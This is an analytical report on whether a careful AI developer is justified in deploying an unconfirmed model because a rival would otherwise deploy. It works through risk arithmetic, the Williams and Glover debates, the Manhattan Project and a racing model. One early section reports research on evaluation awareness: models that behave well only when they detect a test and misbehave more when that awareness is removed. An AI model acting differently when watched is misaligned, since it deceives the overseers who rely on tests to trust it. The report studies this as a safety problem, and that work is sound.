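# Deploying an AI model not confirmed to be aligned because a less careful rival would deploy instead

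## The argument, its premises and the arithmetic

A company that builds advanced AI models may believe a model is safe without being able to show it. One reason people give for deploying such a model anyway, whether to customers or for work inside the company, is that a competitor who checks less will otherwise deploy something worse. This report calls that the comparative argument. People close to these decisions take it seriously. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith holds that only the prospect of someone else building superintelligence could justify trying to build it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, cites the conduct of rivals in its safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), as a reason not to promise restraint unilaterally.

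### Alignment, and why tests cannot confirm it

The kind of safety at issue is alignment. AISI (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute, defines it as whether a model reliably acts as intended, which includes keeping within the limits people set for it. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) notes that people dispute whether "intended" should refer to instructions, preferences, interests or values. The comparative argument needs only a narrow sense of alignment, because the fear is that a model will cause a catastrophe while pursuing something nobody wanted.

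Most of the difficulty is in confirming that the model's behavior is reliable. A developer can test a model in only a finite number of situations, and will then deploy it in situations nobody tried. This is true of any product, but an AI model may also be able to tell a test from real use, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently in each.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, formalised this worry as a theorem. One model behaves well everywhere, and another does so only when it detects a cue associated with testing. If the cue is present throughout the tests, the two models produce the same distribution of results, so no statistical analysis of those results can tell them apart. Santos-Grueiro also built an example by retraining Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download). It complied perfectly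 when the prompt signalled an evaluation explicitly and diverged when the prompt did so implicitly. A failed test still exposes a fault, but a pass is consistent with both kinds of model, and distinguishing them would take evidence from inside the model as well as from its behaviour.

When a researcher trains a model to behave two ways, the result shows only that such models can exist. The evidence about leading models is more worrying. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, found that models now more often distinguish tests from deployment and exploit loopholes in evaluations. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes two experiments which suggest that models act differently when they recognise a test. In one, OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research intervened to remove models' awareness of the test,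 and misbehaviour rose. In the other, Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with that awareness in a model that had shown almost no misalignment in testing, and misbehaviour also rose.

Nobody outside the companies can say how large the effect is in the newest models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reviews Anthropic's published assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, internal evidence connected the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made, up from 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. Anthropic gave almost no estimate of whether those choices were better or worse than the ones the model would otherwise have made. Readers therefore have good reason to think the test results are biased, probably in the model's favor, but they have no way to correct for the bias.

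More realistic tests should help, but they have limits. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many important risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that developers do not yet give to models, so a model given such a task could reasonably suspect a test. Developers also increasingly use AI systems to run safety evaluations, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that human operators may then struggle to verify the oversight. Anthropic expects to keep making a strong case that its models will not commit catastrophic sabotage, but declines to offer guarantees about a technology that may learn to detect and manipulate tests.

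A model is unconfirmed if its developer believes it is probably aligned but cannot show this with the available tests. Every leading model is unconfirmed by that standard, and the comparative argument is about what developers should do until they can confirm alignment.

### The premises

Written out in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. If the careful developer abstains, a less careful rival will deploy. (A less careful rival is a developer of similar capability that tests its models less or accepts more risk.)
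2. The rival's model is more dangerous than the careful developer's.
3. The careful developer's deployment displaces the rival's, meaning that it lowers the chance that the rival's model is deployed.
4. The careful developer's deployment does not make the rival more reckless.
5. No third option is better than both deploying and abstaining.

In conversation people tend to state only the first two premises, that the rival will deploy anyway and that its model is worse. Those two premises do not justify deployment. If both models end up in use, the world has two dangerous models instead of one, even if the additional one is the safer of the two. The argument also needs the safer model to displace the rival's. This might plausibly happen because customers who already have a good product see no reason to switch, or because the rival loses revenue and with it the means to train its next model.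 But these are claims about a market, and they need their own evidence.

The claim that deploying would displace the rival is also in tension with the claim that the rival will deploy regardless. Carlsmith considers the objection that the AI race resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by defecting although all would do better if all held back. On that view, a developer should follow the policy it wants everyone to follow, and stop. Carlsmith replies that some competitors seem set to go ahead whatever anyone else does, so one company's restraint would not lead them to hold back. That is a decent reason to believe that abstaining will not stop the rival, but an equally decent reason to doubt that deploying will, since a competitor that truly ignores what others do cannot be displaced. Anyone making the comparative argument therefore has to explain why the rival would respond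 to competition but not to restraint. One answer is that a company might ignore appeals and still run out of customers.

The obvious third option is coordinated restraint, an enforceable agreement that nobody builds the most dangerous systems until the science has improved. Carlsmith regards this as the clear solution in principle. Less ambitious alternatives include a delay, a release to a small group of users, or giving up the race to do alignment research and publish it. The comparative argument is strongest when none of these options is available, but developers can easily assume that without having tried them.

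### The arithmetic

We can work out how strong each premise must be using four probabilities. Let *u* be the chance that the careful developer's model causes a catastrophe if deployed, and *t* the same chance for the rival's model. Let *q* be the chance that the rival deploys if the careful developer abstains, and *r* the chance that the rival deploys if the careful developer also deploys. Displacement is *q* − *r*.

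If the careful developer abstains, catastrophe requires the rival to deploy and the rival's model to go wrong, which has probability *qt*. If the careful developer deploys, the world escapes only when neither model causes a catastrophe. Treating the two dangers as independent, the chance of escape is (1 − *u*)(1 − *rt*), so deploying carries a risk of

1 − (1 − *u*)(1 − *rt*).

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the verdict can change; nobody has measured any of these quantities. Suppose the careful developer's model has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe (*u* = 0.05), the rival's has a 20% chance (*t* = 0.2), and the rival is 90% likely to deploy if the careful developer abstains (*q* = 0.9). Abstaining then carries a risk of 0.9 × 0.2, or 18%. If the careful developer's deployment cuts the rival's chance of deploying to 60%, the risk of going ahead is 1 − 0.95 × 0.88,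 or 16.4%, and the comparative argument narrowly succeeds. The table varies only the rival's response.

| Effect of deploying on the rival | *r* | *t* after deployment | Risk if deploying | Risk if abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival never deploys | 0 | 20% | 5.0% | 18% |
| Substantial displacement | 0.6 | 20% | 16.4% | 18% |
| Slight displacement | 0.8 | 20% | 20.2% | 18% |
| No displacement | 0.9 | 20% | 22.1% | 18% |
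| Substantial displacement, but the rival hurries | 0.6 | 25% | 19.3% | 18% |

In the first four rows, the careful developer's model is four times safer than the rival's, yet deploying it is still the wrong choice in two of them. In the last row, the rival responds to competition by cutting its testing, which makes its model somewhat more dangerous, and deploying is again the wrong choice. With *r* at 0.6, a rise in the rival's risk from 20% to about 23% is enough to cancel the benefit of deploying.

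Rearranging the formula gives the largest *u* at which deploying still beats abstaining, provided the rival's risk *t* stays put:

*u* < (*q* − *r*)*t* / (1 − *rt*).

With *r* = 0.6 the ceiling is 6.8%, and with *r* = 0.8 it is 2.4%. However, *u* is uncertain for an unconfirmed model. A developer whose tests cannot distinguish a 5% risk from a 10% risk cannot tell whether it is below the 6.8% ceiling. At 10%, the total risk if it deploys is 20.8%, even with substantial displacement. The risk of deploying rises linearly with *u*, so the relevant figure is the average of *u* over everything the developer thinks possible, and this can be high even if the model is probably fine. For example, a 90% chance that the model is nearly harmless, with a risk of 1%, and a 10% chance that it is badly misaligned, with a risk of 40%, give an average of 4.9%. About 4 of those 4.9 percentage points come from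 the unlikely case, which evaluation awareness would hide.

The rival's *t* is no easier to estimate. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) observe that companies often lack the information to judge one another's models and safeguards. They add that bias may lead companies to overrate their own precautions and underrate everyone else's, errors that both make them more likely to deploy.

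The independence assumption is wrong, and the error can favour either side. Developers build their models with similar technology, so if one model turns out to be dangerous, the others probably are too, a point that the LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* makes against its own rough calculation. This overlap strengthens the case for deploying, because a second model adds less danger if it would fail in the same circumstances as the first. In the extreme case, the careful developer's model causes a catastrophe only where the rival's would as well, and the risk of deploying becomes *rt* + (1 − *r*)*u*. That comes to 17% both for slight displacement and for the rival who hurries, which makes deploying the better choice again in both cases. With no displacement at all, deploying is still the worse choice, at 18.5%. However, Williams and colleagues raise the possibility that several escaped models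 could amplify one another's harmful behaviour, in which case two models are worse than the formula implies.

The formula also has no term for a third option, such as an agreement that makes the rival less likely to deploy, but one is easy to add. Even an imperfect agreement could be the better choice. If it lowered the rival's chance of deploying from 90% to 70% while the careful developer abstained, the risk would fall to 14%, below the 16.4% from deploying with substantial displacement.

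### Absolute and marginal risk

Much of the disagreement about the comparative argument comes from confusing absolute risk with marginal risk. Absolute risk is the chance of severe harm from a model, whatever other developers do. In the example it is *u*, which is 5% in every row of the table. Marginal risk is the harm that a model adds to what other available models would cause anyway. In the example it is the difference in risk between deploying and abstaining. For the same model, this ranges from −13 percentage points when the rival gives up entirely to +4.1 points when the rival does not react.

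Safety-critical industries usually set absolute limits on risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites the American aviation rule that a failure which would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. An invented 16.4% chance of catastrophe would far exceed any limit of that sort. The comparative argument can therefore be sound and still support taking a risk that no aviation regulator would consider. Its defenders can accept this and reply that abstaining carries an 18% risk, which exceeds the limit by even more.

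A developer can add little risk even when the total risk is very large. A commenter on *marginal risk is bs* considered a deliberately grim case with three developers, each 80% likely to reach an AI powerful enough to kill everyone and each with only a 10% chance of aligning it. The first to get there settles the outcome. The total risk is 89.28%. With two developers it is 86.4%, so the third adds less than three percentage points. When the risks are small, the proportional increase can be much larger. Williams and colleagues note that if one model carries a 1% chance of a loss of control, a second like it could double the probability, and the formula gives 1.99%.

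Marginal risk also depends on the baseline a developer measures it against. Ziosi and colleagues found AI developers using human performance, the world at some earlier date, the company's own previous model, and competitors' models as baselines. The choice matters because a model may add a great deal of risk compared with 2023 but almost none compared with last month.

The comparative argument faces three objections. First, it may fuel a race to the bottom, in which developers cut safety work to keep up with each other. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes companies that each behave recklessly partly because they expect their competitors to. Second, the argument may justify almost any deployment, since nearly every developer can name another it considers worse. Third, it may create a moving baseline, a standard of acceptable risk that shifts with each release. Every model could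 then look safe enough compared with the last while the total danger grows. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of this outcome.

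## Two older cases: a chemist offered weapons work and the atomic bomb

The comparative argument is older than AI. Physicists acted on it in the 1940s when they built the atomic bomb, and philosophers debated it in the 1970s using an imaginary job in a weapons laboratory. The imaginary case is useful because it stipulates the facts and leaves only the ethics to settle. The bomb shows how much the facts can matter, since the whole project rested on a belief about a rival that turned out to be wrong.

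### George and the weapons laboratory

In *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973), J. J. C. Smart defended utilitarianism, roughly the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences for everyone's well-being, and Bernard Williams attacked it. One of Williams's examples is George, an invented chemist who has just finished his doctorate, is in poor health and cannot find work. His wife supports the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job researching chemical and biological weapons. George says he cannot accept because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the laboratory's work will continue anyway, and that if George refuses, the job will go to someone with no scruples who would push the research harder. He wants George partly because this other candidate alarms him.

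In George's case, the first three premises of the comparative argument are true by stipulation. The rival will certainly take the job if George declines, he will do more harm in it, and there is only one post, so George displaces him completely. A utilitarian will therefore tell George to accept, and Bernard Williams thought a utilitarian would have to find this obvious. Venkatesh, who defends utilitarianism in the doctoral thesis *Utilitarianism and the Social Nature of Persons*, points out that the verdict needs some tacit assumptions, such as that the work would not depress George so badly that his family ended up worse off.

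Bernard Williams thought a utilitarian could not avoid the verdict by counting less direct effects. George may feel terrible about taking the job, but if taking it is right by utilitarian standards, his guilt is irrational, and a consistent utilitarian should give it little or no weight. He may set a bad example, but he is hardly a public figure, and other chemists have probably already made up their minds.

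So the objection has to be to utilitarianism itself. The theory implies what Williams called negative responsibility. If I refuse something knowing that refusing will lead to a worse outcome than accepting, I am responsible for that outcome, even if it depends on somebody else's decision. Williams illustrated this with a second character, Jim, who stumbles on soldiers about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers to free nineteen if Jim will shoot one himself. Williams observed that if Jim refuses and the captain says Jim has left him no alternative, the captain is lying. The captain has his own purposes, and Jim's refusal only leaves him free to pursue them.

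George's opposition to these weapons is also what Williams called a commitment, something a person may build a life around. Under utilitarianism, George must treat it as one source of satisfaction among many and drop it when someone else's ambitions mean that keeping it would lead to a worse outcome. Williams called this "in the most literal sense, an attack on his integrity".

Williams concluded that the utilitarian answer is wrong for George but probably right for Jim, and he offered no rule to separate the two cases. He thought it might matter that Jim's villagers are actual people standing in front of him, while the victims of George's laboratory are hypothetical. This makes integrity hard to use against the comparative argument. Someone who believes that a catastrophe is close will say that the situation resembles Jim's, and that nobody should let nineteen people die to avoid killing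 one themselves. A critic will say that it resembles George's, because both the victims and the rival's future conduct are conjecture.

Utilitarians can reply that George is being squeamish and that others suffer for it. Bernard Williams answered that this begs the question, because it treats George's reluctance as an unpleasant sensation, whereas George experiences it as the judgment that the work is wrong. The British philosopher Jonathan Glover disagreed, arguing that people can discount some moral feelings without losing their integrity. Someone who recoils from animal experiments, for example, may consider their medical benefits and decide that the first reaction was excessive. People also can't tell from a moral feeling alone whether an act is wrong. An atheist raised to attend church may feel guilty about staying in bed on Sunday, and is right to ignore the guilt. Venkatesh accepts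 that a utilitarian must regard every project as dispensable, but argues that this fault is not special to utilitarianism. People depend on one another so heavily that much weaker principles, such as a duty to rescue, also require them to drop their projects when others need them to.

I find it hard to see integrity settling the matter for an institution.

Integrity concerns how a person's actions fit their life. A company has no life in that sense, but its employees do, and integrity may give one of them good grounds to resign. Glover spent most of his effort on the separate question of whether the world is safer after the resignation.

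### Glover on making no difference

Glover's essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975; published in Polish as Glover (2003), *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*) begins with a scientist who justifies taking weapons work by saying that someone else would do it otherwise. Glover distinguished the excuse that an act makes very little difference from the excuse that it makes none, which people tend to confuse.

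The first is often an illusion of scale. Saving one person from starvation matters just as much when millions of others remain hungry. Sometimes, though, a contribution really is tiny, and then the answer depends on how the contributions combine. An election has what Glover called an absolute threshold, a sharp line between winning and losing. If a voter somehow knew that one more vote would produce neither a tie nor a win, casting it would not change the result. In a power shortage, by contrast, each extra heater prolongs the blackout, and the only threshold is in what people can perceive. Someone who runs a heater despite appeals to save electricity may prolong the blackout by a hundredth of a second, which nobody will notice.

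Glover argued that it is a serious mistake to count such imperceptible harms as zero, and he illustrated this with a story. A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit steals one villager's meal, a bowl of a hundred beans. A week later they return with moral doubts, and at one bandit's suggestion, each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit can say that he has harmed nobody perceptibly. Yet all the bowls are empty, and each bandit has eaten a hundred beans, as before.

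Glover concluded that harm of this kind is divisible, so if a hundred similar acts together cause a noticeable harm, each act accounts for a hundredth of it. He made an exception for cases where the small amounts never add up to anything noticeable. If only one person in the country is running a heater, for example, that person has done no harm worth counting. The moving baseline has the same structure as the second raid, with each model release corresponding to a stolen bean.

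Divisibility does not rebut George's excuse, however, because the research will go ahead in full whether or not he contributes. Venkatesh calls this a pre-emption case, in which one person's refusal causes someone else to act in their place, and distinguishes it from overdetermination, in which the others act whatever that person does. When a rival will deploy regardless, the outcome is overdetermined, so the careful developer cannot use George's excuse.

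Glover thought it didn't help to ask what would happen if everyone did the same as George. If we describe George's act fully, the question becomes what would happen if every chemist took such a job whenever an equally qualified person would otherwise take it, and the answer is the same as for George alone. If we leave out what other people would do, following the test can be disastrous. For example, a country that asked only whether universal disarmament would be good might disarm alone and be destroyed.

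Glover thought side effects were a more promising reason to refuse, and he took them more seriously than Bernard Williams did. By refusing, George stays free to look for useful research. A refusal on principle may also slightly lower the standing of weapons work among other scientists, and it lets him campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite. Accepting has bad side effects too. If George plans to do good by working slowly, he must deceive his employer every day, and a habit of deception is hard to confine to one part of his life. Some side effects also reinforce themselves. When people lose confidence in a currency, they sell it, which makes others lose confidence. Glover called such processes spirals. A run of refusals could start one, although nobody can say how many it would take.

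The size of these effects depends on who refuses. Glover remarked that someone like Bertrand Russell could make a large difference where most people would make hardly any. A leading company is much closer to Russell's position than to George's, so its example counts for more, whether it deploys or refuses.

Still, Glover did not think side effects always outweigh the reasons to take the job. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other job prospects might be right to accept it. Glover concluded that "someone else will" is a valid argument whose factual premises are usually false.

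### Whether the argument justifies almost anything

That conclusion is uncomfortable because it also seems to excuse working as a contract killer or as the chief torturer for a police state. As Glover himself noted, there will always be someone else willing to do those jobs.

People in many respectable jobs can also argue that someone else would do the work if they refused. Venkatesh discusses Chuck Prince, who ran the bank Citigroup before the financial crisis of 2007–8. Citigroup had avoided the new securities built on mortgage debt, and its profits lagged behind its rivals'. From 2005 Prince had the bank expand rapidly into them. If he had held back, the bank would have kept losing business to competitors, or its owners would have replaced him with someone willing. Prince could tell himself that his caution would have changed nothing, and he may have been right, but the bankers who reasoned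 this way helped to cause the crisis.

Every candidate for a dangerous job except the least careful can point to someone worse. If they all accept for that reason whenever they are asked, the job is always filled, and the most scrupulous chemists in the country end up staffing a weapons laboratory that none of them wanted. Bad actors can also exploit this reasoning. Bernard Williams observed that a utilitarian must always take the least bad action that will prevent the worst outcome, and that an opponent who knows this can raise the stakes.

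One way to limit the argument is to demand evidence about the replacement. A torturer would have to show that a particular person stood ready to take over, that this person would be crueller, and that the torturer's own conduct would stay milder, which few could do. Even George's evidence is thin when viewed from outside the story. He has only the word of a man who is trying to recruit him, and he badly needs the money.

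The evidence must also still hold after George accepts the job. He reduces the harm only while he works more slowly than his rival would have. Venkatesh notes that pre-emption continues within a job, because an employee who refuses an order knows that the boss will give the task to someone else, and perhaps dismiss the employee. If George's manager complains about his pace, George faces the original argument again, this time as a reason to speed up. After enough rounds, he may be doing what the zealous colleague would have done. A demand for evidence would therefore rule out most abuses of the argument, but it sets no limit in principle, because it would allow even torture by someone who could prove that a crueller torturer would otherwise do it.

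Absolute prohibitions would stop the torturer. Schummer (2018), in *Ethics of Chemical Weapons Research*, argues that both utilitarianism and duty-based theories condemn research into chemical weapons, which suggests that people who disagree about ethics could still agree on a ban. Glover was sceptical of prohibitions in general. People can excuse so many acts by saying they make no difference that the list of prohibitions would be enormous, and nobody has explained what should go on it. A long list is also dangerous, because it may rule out every option in an emergency. He considered a softer version, taken from Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture, that a person may have to let a lie come into the world but need not help it. Glover admired people who live like this but thought the principle could lead them to give too much weight to their own purity.

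Making the prohibition more flexible tends to defeat its purpose. If every chemist obeyed the rule "do not work on chemical weapons", there would be no such weapons. Venkatesh considers adding "except when doing so would make a positive difference" and finds that the rule then protects no one, because George and every chemist in his position qualify for the exception. Asking each chemist to play a part in the best overall pattern of behaviour also fails. In the best pattern, George accepts and all the other chemists refuse, since one chemist cannot sustain a weapons programme and George's family would have an income, but every chemist can make the same argument. Venkatesh's remedy is to apply the utilitarian test to groups as well as individuals, so we can ask what chemists should do together. This brings the third option, an agreement, back into the comparative argument.

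A ceiling on absolute harm forbids anyone from imposing more than a certain risk, whatever the next candidate would do. William Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years, comes close to this view in *Principles for the AGI Race*. He suggests that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending the world would probably have been too high for the first atomic test. Ideally, he would like developers to prove that a system's risk is acceptable regardless of its benefits, but he doubts that anyone will understand AI well enough to do so. As a fallback, he proposes that the benefits should exceed the harms by a wide margin. Benefits 1.1 times as large as the harms would not justify imposing a serious risk on others, but benefits ten times as large might.

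That ten-to-one margin would change the verdict in the worked example. With substantial displacement, deploying removed 6 percentage points of risk from the rival's model and added 4.4 from the careful developer's, a ratio of about 1.4. To reach ten to one, the careful developer's model would need a risk below about 0.7%, compared with 6.8% without the margin. But the risk allowed under a margin still rises with the rival's risk, so a sufficiently reckless competitor would justify almost any risk. Only a fixed ceiling on risk prevents each candidate from justifying their choice by pointing to the next.

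A ceiling on risk will sometimes forbid the safer of two bad outcomes, and Glover would object that other people would suffer for that. It also requires someone to measure the risk, which the developer of an unconfirmed model cannot do. Still, a developer that cannot show its risk is under the ceiling at least knows what it has failed to show. If it only compared its risk with a rival's, it would have to estimate the rival's risk as well, and people have been badly wrong about rivals before.

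### The German bomb

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus. Many of the physicists who understood that this might lead to a weapon were refugees from Hitler. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, prepared with the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilárd, warning President Roosevelt that an enormously powerful bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Liverpool, began research on a bomb that autumn. He reasoned that if Hitler got one, only the threat of retaliation in kind could stop him from using it.

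In Rotblat's version of the argument, an Allied bomb could prevent a German attack only by deterring it, so the argument did not depend on stopping Germany from building its own bomb. In a 1985 memoir he conceded that this reasoning had been weak even on its own terms, since Hitler in his last days might well have ordered the destruction of London whatever the consequences for Germany.

The premise about the rival was reasonable in 1939 and became steadily less so. In 1942 the German authorities decided against an industrial effort to build a bomb, though their scientists kept working towards a reactor. The Allies did not know this. In November 1944 Alsos, an American intelligence mission with the physicist Samuel Goudsmit as its scientific leader, captured papers in Strasbourg which showed that Germany was nowhere near making a bomb.

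Rotblat had by then moved to Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the bomb. When he learned late in 1944 that the Germans had given up on building one, he asked to leave, and he left on Christmas Eve. Historians usually count him as the only scientist who left the project for reasons of conscience. His example could hardly have started one of Glover's spirals, because he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was going. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland.

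Rotblat recalled that other people's reasons for staying had little to do with Germany. The most common was scientific curiosity. They wanted to find out whether the calculations were right, and would discuss the bomb's use after the test. Others expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. A third group agreed that the work should have stopped once the German threat had gone, but feared that saying so would harm their careers. Robert Wilson, another physicist at Los Alamos, remembered the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, arguing that the world had to learn about the weapon before it settled the peace, or the next war would be fought with it. Wilson later wished he had stopped to think when Germany surrendered in May 1945, but said that leaving had not occurred to him.

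Some of these reasons were serious. The war with Japan was still killing large numbers of people, and a scientist could honestly have joined the project for one purpose and stayed for another. But the new reasons needed their own evidence and debate, and because the project was already under way, work continued without anyone having to win that debate. The original justification was the risk that Germany would build a bomb, and that was no longer in prospect. In the notation of the worked example, *q* had fallen to almost zero, so abstaining carried hardly any risk from the original rival.

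The project's leaders were thinking about countries other than Germany well before the evidence came in. In May 1943 the committee overseeing the project discussed the Japanese fleet as a first target. Rotblat remembered General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, saying at a dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. The project then helped that rival build its own bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed the project's designs to Moscow, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed the American plutonium weapon.

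Saunders, who imagines himself as a physicist of the 1940s, sees the scientists' loss of control as a large part of the lesson. Einstein and Szilárd had some power over the idea when fear of Germany led them to write to Roosevelt, but almost none over the weapon by the end, when that fear had lifted. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing had he known that Germany would fail to build a bomb. In July 1945 Szilárd organised a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan before publicly offering terms of surrender. The petition never reached Truman, and Groves responded by looking for evidence that Szilárd had broken the law.

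Saunders draws several rules for AI developers from this history. Anyone who justifies dangerous work by a race should write down in advance what would end the race, and have a plan for stopping. They should keep checking how close the rival is, because the rival may not be racing at all. He suspects that the Allies could have learned sooner that Germany was not close to a bomb. Developers should also try the alternatives, including negotiation, even when these look unlikely to work. An AI company could stop making its models more capable and work on making the existing ones reliable; he does not expect it to send everyone home.

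An exit condition would be harder to write for AI than it was for the bomb. Rotblat had one rival in mind, and captured documents could show that it had failed. Several AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, started from similar reasoning about one another, and when one competitor falls behind, another usually takes its place. A developer that promised to stop once every less careful rival was far behind might therefore never have to stop.

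## A mathematical model of a race between developers

Rivals choose how careful to be partly by watching one another, but the arithmetic of the comparative argument treated the rival's recklessness as fixed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small model of that choice, which economists writing about AI races in 2026 still cite. One of the model's variables is how much each developer dreads a rival's success, so it can be used to state precisely the objection that the comparative argument fuels races.

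### The set-up

Several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, *c*, is a random number between 0 and a maximum µ. Each team then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability equal to the winner's *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster.

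A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins. A team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. (Teams could hate each other even more than that, but the model leaves such cases out.)

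The maximum µ determines how much capability matters compared with skimping on safety. When µ is large, the teams' capabilities usually differ by more than any team could gain by skimping. When µ is close to 0, skimping is almost the only way to win.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. They suggest that real teams might reach it gradually, each cutting safety a little in response to the others' cuts.

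### How safe the leader can afford to be

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. The leader would like to be perfectly safe and still win, but whether this is possible depends on how the runner-up would respond.

If the runner-up lets the leader win at safety level *s*, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, and the runner-up values that success at 1 − *e*. Its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). To win instead, it has to make up the whole lead by cutting precautions, which means choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ. Its expected payoff is then about *s* − Δ. Overtaking is worthwhile if

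*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader can therefore hold off the runner-up only by keeping its safety level at or below Δ/*e*. Safety cannot exceed 1, so the leader chooses Δ/*e* or 1, whichever is smaller. This matches the result in *Racing to the Precipice*. The table shows the leader's choice for a lead of 0.2.

| Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster | Chance of disaster if the runner-up overtook |
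|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 80% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 100% |

The teams and the technology are the same in every row, so the risk rises from zero to 80% only because losing matters more to the teams.

For example, if enmity is 0.5 and both teams start at full safety, the runner-up expects 0.5 if it lets the leader win, but almost 0.8 if it cuts its safety to just below 0.8 and wins. The leader can regain first place by cutting its safety very slightly, and the runner-up then cuts a little further. This continues until the leader's safety is down to 0.4. The runner-up would then have to go below 0.2 to overtake, which is no better for it than losing.

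The last column of the table is awkward for the comparative argument. In every row, the leader can truthfully say that if it had not won, a rival with a 20-point higher chance of disaster would have. This is what the argument requires a developer to show. Yet in the middle row, both teams would prefer a race at full safety. The leader's expected payoff would rise from 0.4 to 1, and the runner-up's from 0.2 to 0.5, even though the runner-up would still lose.

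### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know no team's capability, including their own. They think the second case resembles AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

A team that knows nothing has to weigh averages. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning rather than losing is worth *se* to it. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if it wins, which happens one time in *n* when there are *n* teams. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives a safety level of µ/(*en*), again with a maximum of 1. Putting numbers into the formulas for all three cases, with µ = 1, gives these chances of disaster:

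| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Only own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Adding teams makes every column worse here, but it can lower the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then cut corners, and the more teams there are, the less likely it is that the best of them is weak. With µ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%.

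More surprisingly, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, because then no team can react to a close race. When teams can see one another's capabilities, a leader with a close rival knows it has to skimp on safety to stay ahead. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know every team's capability or only their own depends on enmity and on µ.

I would not rely on this result for today's AI companies, because each team in the model chooses its safety level only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously adjust their speed as they watch each other. In that model, secrecy does harm because a firm that can hide its internal AI models for a while can build up a lead before its rival responds, which makes mutual restraint harder to sustain. The later model is much closer to the situation of AI companies,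 which release models every few months and study each other's closely.

### Fear of a rival works like enmity

Enmity measures how much a team dislikes a rival's *safe* victory. People who make the comparative argument usually fear instead that the rival's AI will not be safe, but the two concerns are equivalent in this model.

Suppose the runner-up has no enmity but believes that the leader's AI, even if it looks safe, has a probability *h* of causing a disaster. The runner-up then expects *s*(1 − *h*) from letting the leader win. This is the earlier expression with *h* in place of *e*, so a 50% suspicion has the same effect as an enmity of 0.5. With a lead of 0.2, that suspicion pushes the leader down to a safety level of 0.4. The pressure is the same even if the leader is honest and the suspicion is wrong.

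Suspicion also adds to existing enmity. When the lead is 0.2, an enmity of 0.2 creates no chance of disaster. If the runner-up also thinks there is a three-in-eight chance that the leader's AI has a hidden fault, it behaves as if its enmity were 0.5, and the chance of disaster rises to 60%.

When capabilities are public, the leader cuts safety because of what the runner-up believes about the leader, not because of its own fears. So in this version of the model, a leading company does no damage by worrying about less careful rivals. The damage comes from those rivals having the same worry about the leader, which they may well have. When nobody knows who is ahead, each team's fear directly lowers its own safety.

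*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier companion to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, models distrust explicitly. Two firms would each prefer to stop developing a dangerous technology if the other stopped too, but each suspects that the other might be a "crazy type" that never stops. If trust is low enough, disaster is certain in every equilibrium, even when both firms are rational. With moderate trust, they might stop at once or race to the end. With high trust, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever.

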